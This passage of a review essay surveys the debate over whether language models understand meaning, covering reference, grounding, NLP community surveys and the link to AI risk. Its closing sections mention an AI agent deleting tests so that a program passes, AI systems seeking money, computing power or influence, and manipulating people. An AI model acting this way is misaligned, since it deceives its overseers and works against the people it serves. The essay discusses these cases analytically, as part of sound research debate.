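Mandelkern and Linzen's own answer, which doesn't require the octopus to find anything, starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing true about him. A chain of people, each of whom picked up the name from someone else, connects Luke to Peano.

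"Coconut" has a chain like that too, and A and B, who handle coconuts, are links in it. The octopus got the word from them. He received only dots and dashes, but for Mandelkern and Linzen the word's history may be enough for it to refer, whether or not he knows that history. This also deals with the two pairs of islands, since each octopus's word refers to whatever his own islanders were talking about.

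They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They say that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and they offer a case to weaken the intuition that it can't. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen on which he exchanges text with people outside, and gradually learns to write sensible messages. Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined the community. The comparison is a little too favorable to language models, because Izzy is human and can ask for something and see what happens, which Bender and Koller count as more than form.

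A more serious worry is that passing on a name seems to require an intention. Saul Kripke, who made the historical view famous, noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. To preserve the reference, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but objects that cases like Luke's don't make intentions irrelevant, because one can intend to refer to something without knowing what it is like. The objection is fair, and Mandelkern and Linzen concede most of it. They leave open whether a model could have an unspoken intention to follow its community's usage, and ask only that nobody hold models to a higher standard than children.

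Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to explain reference without the intention. He assumes that language models have no mental states. He argues that Kripke needed only some guarantee that a name keeps its earlier use, and that a person's intention is one way to provide it. Training is another, because it makes the model use names as its texts do. Koch extends this argument from names to a much wider class of words. On his account, the octopus's words would refer even if the octopus were a machine.

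Søgaard finds the historical view too permissive. A model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same links to human writers as the best model trained on the same texts. Defenders can accept that if such a model happened to print "coconut", the word would refer, and add that reference was never supposed to measure understanding. This saves the view, but it means that the octopus's words could refer even if he understood almost nothing.

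### Norms instead of grounding

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks the search for a connection between symbols and things is a mistake. He traces the symbol grounding problem to a theory on which the mind computes with hidden symbols. Nobody uses those symbols in conversation, so it is reasonable to ask how they get a meaning. But people do use words like "coconut", and they treat some uses as correct and others as mistakes. Gubelmann argues that these norms give the word its meaning, and that they leave patterns in text from which a model can learn them.

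To show that the octopus doesn't need a different kind of input, he adds two islanders, C and D, who are world-class experts in fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give good advice to A without ever having seen a stick. If this is right, the octopus in the original story lacked information about bears that more messages could have supplied. But the example doesn't show that the octopus would know what its advice was about, which is Bender and Koller's main concern.

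The weak point is that some norms for using a word mention the thing itself. In Gubelmann's own example, people use "this is a dog" to claim that whatever they are pointing at is a dog. Someone who says "this is a coconut" while holding a mango has broken a rule, and the octopus can't check for himself whether anyone has. He can learn that people correct each other and what they say when they do. Whether that amounts to knowing the rule is more or less the original question.

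Gubelmann replies by pointing to how well language models perform. His view predicts no limit in principle on what they can do with language, and they keep passing tests that people thought were beyond them. But someone who believes in structural matches would expect the same successes. Gubelmann's argument also depends on models being poor at systematic reasoning, since he argues that as long as they are, there is no reason to credit them with inner symbols. He accepts that better evidence could overturn this, and models reason much better now than they did in 2024.

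### Could feedback supply the connection?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding". A system might connect "coconut" to the fruit itself, to the sight and feel of one, to other words, to a partner's understanding of the word, or to entries in a database. They argue that only the connection to the fruit solves the grounding problem, because the others lead from one representation to another. Adding pictures therefore doesn't automatically solve it, since a system that learns to pair photographs with captions may have learned only which representations go together.

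The account they prefer requires a state inside the system to carry information about coconuts and to have the function of doing so. Functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals still have them. A model can meet the first requirement because people who know about coconuts wrote the texts it learned from. Feedback can help it meet the second. Suppose that after learning to predict text, a model gives two answers about coconuts, and people judge which is more accurate. Training then strengthens whatever produced the better answer. If the model keeps some internal state because it helps the model get coconuts right, that state has acquired the function of tracking coconuts. Error is possible because the state can perform that function badly.

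The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a marginal procedure can't be what gives a model's words meaning, because models are already impressive before it begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good reply, which is that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, and that simple animals have meaningful internal states. A harder question is whether the procedure leads a model to track coconuts or only people's opinions about coconuts, since the judges can only prefer what they believe to be accurate. One could test this with cases where the judges are wrong.

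Feedback doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière's more controversial claim is that predicting text can sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that it kept track of the board, and when they changed a piece in its internal record, its predictions changed to suit the new position. Othello has strict rules and few kinds of object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same thing in ordinary text only in limited areas.

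### Where the disagreement lies

Søgaard sorts the debate by three questions. The first is whether an author grants models inferential meaning, which concerns links between pieces of text, or referential meaning as well. The second is whether reference comes from causes inside the model or outside it, and the third is whether only chatbots trained on feedback have it. He counts 16 combinations of answers, finds five in the literature, and defends a sixth, in which models and chatbots alike have both kinds of meaning and reference comes from causes both inside and outside the model. Colour words might depend more on an internal map and names more on history. He suspects that people who deny models any meaning mostly agree with people who grant them only inferential meaning. That seems plausible, since few would now deny that models can draw inferences from one sentence to another.

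Søgaard argues against the chatbots-only view by imagining a model so good that training on feedback changes none of its numbers. The original and the chatbot are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot's words refer to coconuts, and the same difference holds between copies of the two. Søgaard calls this absurd. But the octopuses under the two cables could also be identical, and an externalist would still say that their words stand for different fruits. Coelho Mollo and Millière openly accept such consequences. (They also no longer fit the chatbots-only label, given what they say about Othello.) Søgaard's sixth position lets outside causes contribute to reference, so it seems to face similar cases.

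No test of the two identical models could reveal which one's words refer, so this dispute is about what should count as reference. Whether a rich network of inferences should be called "meaning" is also a question of definition. Experiments could, however, answer Williams's question about which pattern a model exploits, and the question of whether feedback teaches a model about coconuts or about the judges. Those answers would matter even to someone with no interest in the word "meaning".

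### Reference without intent

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, but he still doesn't have the communicative intent that Bender and Koller say he lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model refers to anything by using them. They also note that Bender and Koller's main claim is about what a system can learn, which is a different question. Among other defenders of reference, Koch also distinguishes between words referring and speakers referring, and Coelho Mollo and Millière set communicative intent aside.

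Someone who copies out a telegram in a language she can't read passes on words that refer, even though she doesn't know what the sender wanted. The octopus might be in the same position when A writes that she has no coconuts left. To understand her in Bender and Koller's sense, he would have to work out whether she is asking for help or just complaining, and he can't learn that from the history of the word "coconut".

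The octopus does have one intent, because he is lonely and wants A to keep writing. This doesn't mean that language models have intents, but Piantadosi and Hill argue that they probably do. They think large models plan implicitly as they produce a sentence and take some account of its consequences. A model might also learn about other people's intents, because knowing what someone wants makes it easier to predict what they will write next, a point Mandelkern and Linzen take from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Knowing what A wants would help the octopus with her message about the coconuts, but only if he can work it out from the messages, and a theory of reference can't show that he can.

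## How divided is the ACL community, and what follows for arguments about AI risk?

Two years after the octopus paper, NLP researchers were almost evenly divided over its main claim. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, conducted in May and June 2022. It asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent said yes. The share rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from other kinds of data, such as images or a robot's sensors. Respondents also guessed each other's answers, and their average guess for text-only models was 49 per cent, so as a group they judged the split accurately.

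The even split may partly reflect who answered. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. More than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter. Of the respondents, 58 per cent were in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of ACL members, and only 8 per cent were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26 per cent of members. This matters because 61 per cent of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, but only 31 per cent of those in Europe did. If the survey had had the same share of Americans as the ACL, the overall figure would have been nearer 45 per cent. This rough estimate treats the other respondents as typical of ACL members outside the United States, which is a big assumption because so few people in Asia answered.

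Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should. Two researchers who agreed on what a model can do could therefore have given opposite answers, and people holding any of the five positions that Søgaard found in the literature had to answer yes or no. The answers about models trained on other kinds of data besides text are more revealing, because a third of respondents denied that even these could understand language, although Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover them. Those researchers must have had some other reason for doubt, or have thought the octopus paper proves more than it does.

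### Did belief in understanding go with fear?

In the same survey, 36 per cent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents wrote that they would have agreed with a milder wording. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the results.

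Researchers who believed that language models understand were more likely to believe that recent work is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The correlation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Any correlation between the answers about understanding and catastrophe was no stronger than 0.28, the weakest of the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, since that pair isn't among the 20. If researchers thought that only a system that understands could be so dangerous, those two answers should be correlated.

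Some details suggest that many respondents treated understanding and catastrophic risk as separate questions. Women were less likely than men to think that a text-only model could understand language (37 per cent against 58), but more likely to think a catastrophe plausible (46 per cent of women did). Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that vary together, and found belief in a possible catastrophe grouped with the view that most NLP research is of dubious value, not with confidence in large models. That group accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, so it is weak evidence at most. But the combination makes sense, because someone who thinks AI systems work badly has good reason to fear putting them in charge of anything important.

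### After ChatGPT

None of these respondents had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) later surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent thought current systems were intelligent. But when asked which abilities the systems lacked, 36 per cent selected understanding, which Højer and colleagues read as a change from the even split of 2022.

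The comparison is shaky because the 2022 question was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the newer one was about existing systems and was answered by a different mix of researchers. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks these systems have the feature. Only 53 per cent ticked "embodiment" as something that systems like ChatGPT lack, although ChatGPT has no body. The differences within the newer survey are easier to interpret, because everyone answered the same question. About 56 per cent of students called current systems intelligent, while 77 per cent of senior researchers said they weren't, as did 86 per cent of computational linguists.

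### What is the ACL for?

Bender's presidential address at the ACL's August 2024 conference in Bangkok, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, moved the argument from what models can learn to what the ACL should study. She contrasted her field's questions, such as how languages differ and how well a technique works for a given purpose, with the AI industry's question of how to build "thinking machines". She argued that people who set out to prove a machine intelligent do worse research. In her view, they train on datasets so large that they have no clean test data left, and they demand comparisons with commercial models whose makers keep the details secret. As reviewers, they dismiss careful work on a single language because it doesn't use a large language model.

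Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (2024). He agreed that ACL is not an AI conference, but he called the AI in Bender's slides a straw man. She attributes beliefs to the field such as that humanity's destiny is to merge with machines, but academic AI conferences are mostly about other things. He also defended research on commercial models, arguing that scientists often have to study what they can't fully observe.

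Goldberg's best point is that papers on reasoning count as work on language. He at first felt they weren't about language any more, but changed his mind because people reason in language, and because forming and answering "communicative intents" takes reasoning. The second reason uses Bender's own account of meaning against her, since a guest who works out why the cook wants the window open is reasoning. Bender could answer that she objects to the ambition of building thinking machines, not to the study of reasoning. But it is hard to tell from her slides whether she makes that distinction, because they list "human-like" reasoning among the AI questions.

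Goldberg also helped prove the theorem that Merrill and colleagues offered in support of the octopus paper. A researcher can evidently doubt that text alone is enough for meaning and still want the ACL to welcome work on reasoning. David Mortensen, a computational linguist, wanted an even broader ACL. In ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, he called AI a marketing term and argued that linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belong at the conference. But he recognised Bender's complaint about reviewers from his own experience. One had marked down a linguistics paper of his because its machine-learning methods were familiar.

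In July 2026, Phil Resnik of the University of Maryland supported Bender's worry about the field in a keynote at ACL, summarized in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*. He said that computational linguistics was suffering a "success catastrophe". In his view, researchers now care more about new methods than about earlier knowledge, more about language as a way of getting information in and out of AI systems than about language itself, and more about jobs in industry than about adding to what people know. He also said that quality control in reviewing had collapsed because of the many papers that use a language model to raise a score. Another keynote speaker, Yue Zhang, estimated that the ACL had grown more than thirtyfold in two decades, according to the conference programme from ACL (2026).

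Steven Bird of Charles Darwin University made a more radical case at the same conference. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2026), he blames large AI companies for worsening three crises: damage to the environment, the decline of critical thinking and community life, and the loss of minority languages. He asks why the ACL lets Meta sponsor its conference, and proposes separate reviewing for critical research and a publication track for policy. He cites the octopus paper only briefly, for the claim that language models are far removed from natural language. His main charges don't depend on that claim, since data centres would use just as much water if the models understood language. Bird is too quick to call the benefits of AI "imaginary". He is responding to a consultancy's promises about ending poverty, but people already use models for many more ordinary things.

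### What Bender and Koller think now

Bender has kept her position and applied it to newer systems. In March 2025 she debated whether language models understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a 2023 paper reporting "sparks" of AGI in such models. According to the host's account, Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it, much as A makes sense of the octopus's reply about the catapult. She added that anyone who claims more needs extraordinary evidence, including access to the training data. Bubeck replied that understanding "is in the eye of the beholder" and that one has to judge it by probing the system in conversation. If Bender is right, that is a poor test, because conversation is where people are most likely to supply the sense themselves. Bubeck also suggested asking whether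 a chatbot has helped its user to understand something, which is useful to know but doesn't settle whether the chatbot itself understands.

Koller is more impressed by the models but still denies that they can fully understand. The abstract of his lecture *LLMs for language and reasoning* (2026) praises the text and code they produce, but says that the way developers train them "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". This claim is weaker than the 2020 thesis because "human-level" leaves room for some lesser understanding. But it also needs more support than the octopus argument can give, because Koller is talking about systems such as ChatGPT, whose training goes beyond text.

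### From "no understanding" to "no danger"

Bender linked her view of meaning to the harms of AI in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together by how likely they are to occur together, without reference to their meaning. In 2023 an open letter cited the paper in support of a pause in AI research. Bender and her co-authors objected in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that the letter directed attention to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

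Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop this view in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Its cover text calls the fear that AI will take over the world a symptom of hype. net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025) reports that in the book itself, Bender and Hanna treat people who predict doom and people who predict paradise as fundamentally alike, because both ignore the harm that AI is doing now.

Their argument seems to be roughly that language models produce likely text but understand nothing, while stories about AI taking over depend on a machine having a mind. The stories would therefore be fiction, and the real harm would come from people who deploy text generators or trust the generated text.

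The last claim is true of a great deal of harm, and would be even if models understood perfectly. But identifying who is responsible doesn't settle how bad the harm could get, since a company could also deploy a system that caused a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether worrying about future harms draws attention away from present ones. In the metasurvey, researchers who considered AGI an important concern also tended to worry about carbon emissions and about releasing systems that are easy to misuse. Members of under-represented minorities were especially likely to consider a catastrophe plausible (53 per cent), which Michael and colleagues tentatively attribute to the harm that technology already does to these groups.

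The weak step in the argument is from "no understanding" to "no danger." It requires the premise that a system must understand to be dangerous, which the octopus paper doesn't argue for.

### Danger without understanding

Many people who worry about AI think that danger depends on what systems can do, whatever their words mean. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, who later co-wrote the metasurvey, gives the main reason in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He accepts Bender and Koller's argument on some common definitions of meaning. But he points out that on those definitions, a translation system works without meaning even if it consults a detailed internal model of the world for every sentence, as long as it built that model from text. So we can't use the argument to predict how well the system will translate, or that it will be harmless. Koller did use the thesis to predict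 behaviour, but in that case every success at a dangerous task is evidence against it.

Hacking is a good test, because by 2026 language models could find flaws in real software and write programs to exploit them. Suppose a model writes a program to break into a hospital's computers. Unlike A, who had to supply the meaning of the octopus's praise, the hospital's server just runs the program. If the program works, the patients' records are exposed whether or not the model's word "password" refers to passwords.

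The example is also a problem for anyone who says that the model grasps nothing. Finding a flaw involves noticing that a program computes something its author didn't want, so a model that reliably finds flaws has learned something about what programs mean, in Bender and Koller's own sense. Bender and Koller can accept this and keep their thesis, because it is about models that learn from text alone, and the leading models don't.

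Someone with bad intentions can use an AI hacking tool to attack a hospital, even if the tool has no intentions of its own. Bowman describes the usual argument that a system might also do harm without being directed to. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to gather money, computing power or influence, because they make success more likely. He calls none of the arguments for catastrophe conclusive. Unlike the risk of misuse, this argument depends on whether systems plan and pursue goals persistently. The octopus paper is about communicative intents and doesn't settle that question.

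### When misunderstanding is the danger

Understanding matters more for the safety of systems that carry out instructions. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to get a program to pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. In Bender and Koller's terms, it found the standing meaning of the request but not the communicative intent, which was to get a working program. If they are right that models can't recover intents, people have more reason to fear giving models power.

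Bowman describes a related problem in training. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a measurable substitute, which may work well in familiar situations and fail badly in new ones. A system that could work out what its developers meant would at least have the information it needed to do better.

However, a system can know what people want and still act against their interests, as a swindler does. The agent that deleted the tests may have known that the programmer would object, and the deletion alone doesn't show whether it did. Better understanding would prevent some accidents, but it could also make a system better at manipulating people. So the claim that models understand is no more reassuring by itself than the claim that they don't.

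### Claiming too little and claiming too much

Bowman mainly discusses how researchers describe what models can do. He defines "underclaiming" as suggesting that the best systems are less capable than they are, and he finds three common forms of it.

One mistake Bowman describes is using old failures as evidence about new models. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage made question-answering systems much less accurate. On one version of the test, the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100. A 2019 model scored 69, but researchers kept citing the original result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also examined ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models and found that none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

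Researchers also cite the octopus paper for things it doesn't show. One group cited it as though it had found that particular models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in their tests. Another used it to motivate a new training technique that still gave the model only form, which Bender and Koller argue can't teach a model meaning.

The remaining problem comes from tests that consist only of questions some model got wrong. That model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made from his or her own disagreements with the majority. Bowman criticises the stochastic parrots paper for relying on results from a related kind of test when it says that language models involve no actual understanding. (In that case weaker models had picked the questions, which makes the distortion less direct.)

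Bowman thinks that underclaiming hurts the people whom critics of AI want to protect. A company that uses a model to sort job applications can see that the model saves time. If researchers tell the company that the model understands nothing, it may ignore them when they correctly say that the model is biased. He also thinks underclaiming leaves governments and researchers less prepared for more capable systems. If fears of catastrophe are unfounded, he adds, showing this would also be valuable and would require an accurate picture of what models can do.

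Sceptics answer that overclaiming does more damage. Bender told the audience at the 2025 debate that synthetic text is "worse than nothing" in education, healthcare and law, and people are more likely to accept it there if they believe it comes from something that understands them. Bowman agrees that hype is real and harmful, and that it is probably worst in company publicity and the press. Neither side offers measurements of how much harm each kind of error does, so Bowman's scenario of a company that stops listening and the idea that talk of superintelligence sells chatbots to hospitals are both plausible guesses.

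Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model probably depends on the decision. A court considering letting a chatbot advise defendants should worry most about overestimating it, whereas a hospital protecting its network should worry about underestimating what an attacker's model can do. *The AI Con* is more persuasive on the first kind of decision than on the second. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the technology. These criticisms hardly affect what the book says about working conditions or energy, but they seriously weaken an argument that nobody need fear what the technology can do. Bowman's remedy would help with both errors. He asks anyone who reports that a model failed to say which model it was, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was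 designed to trick it.
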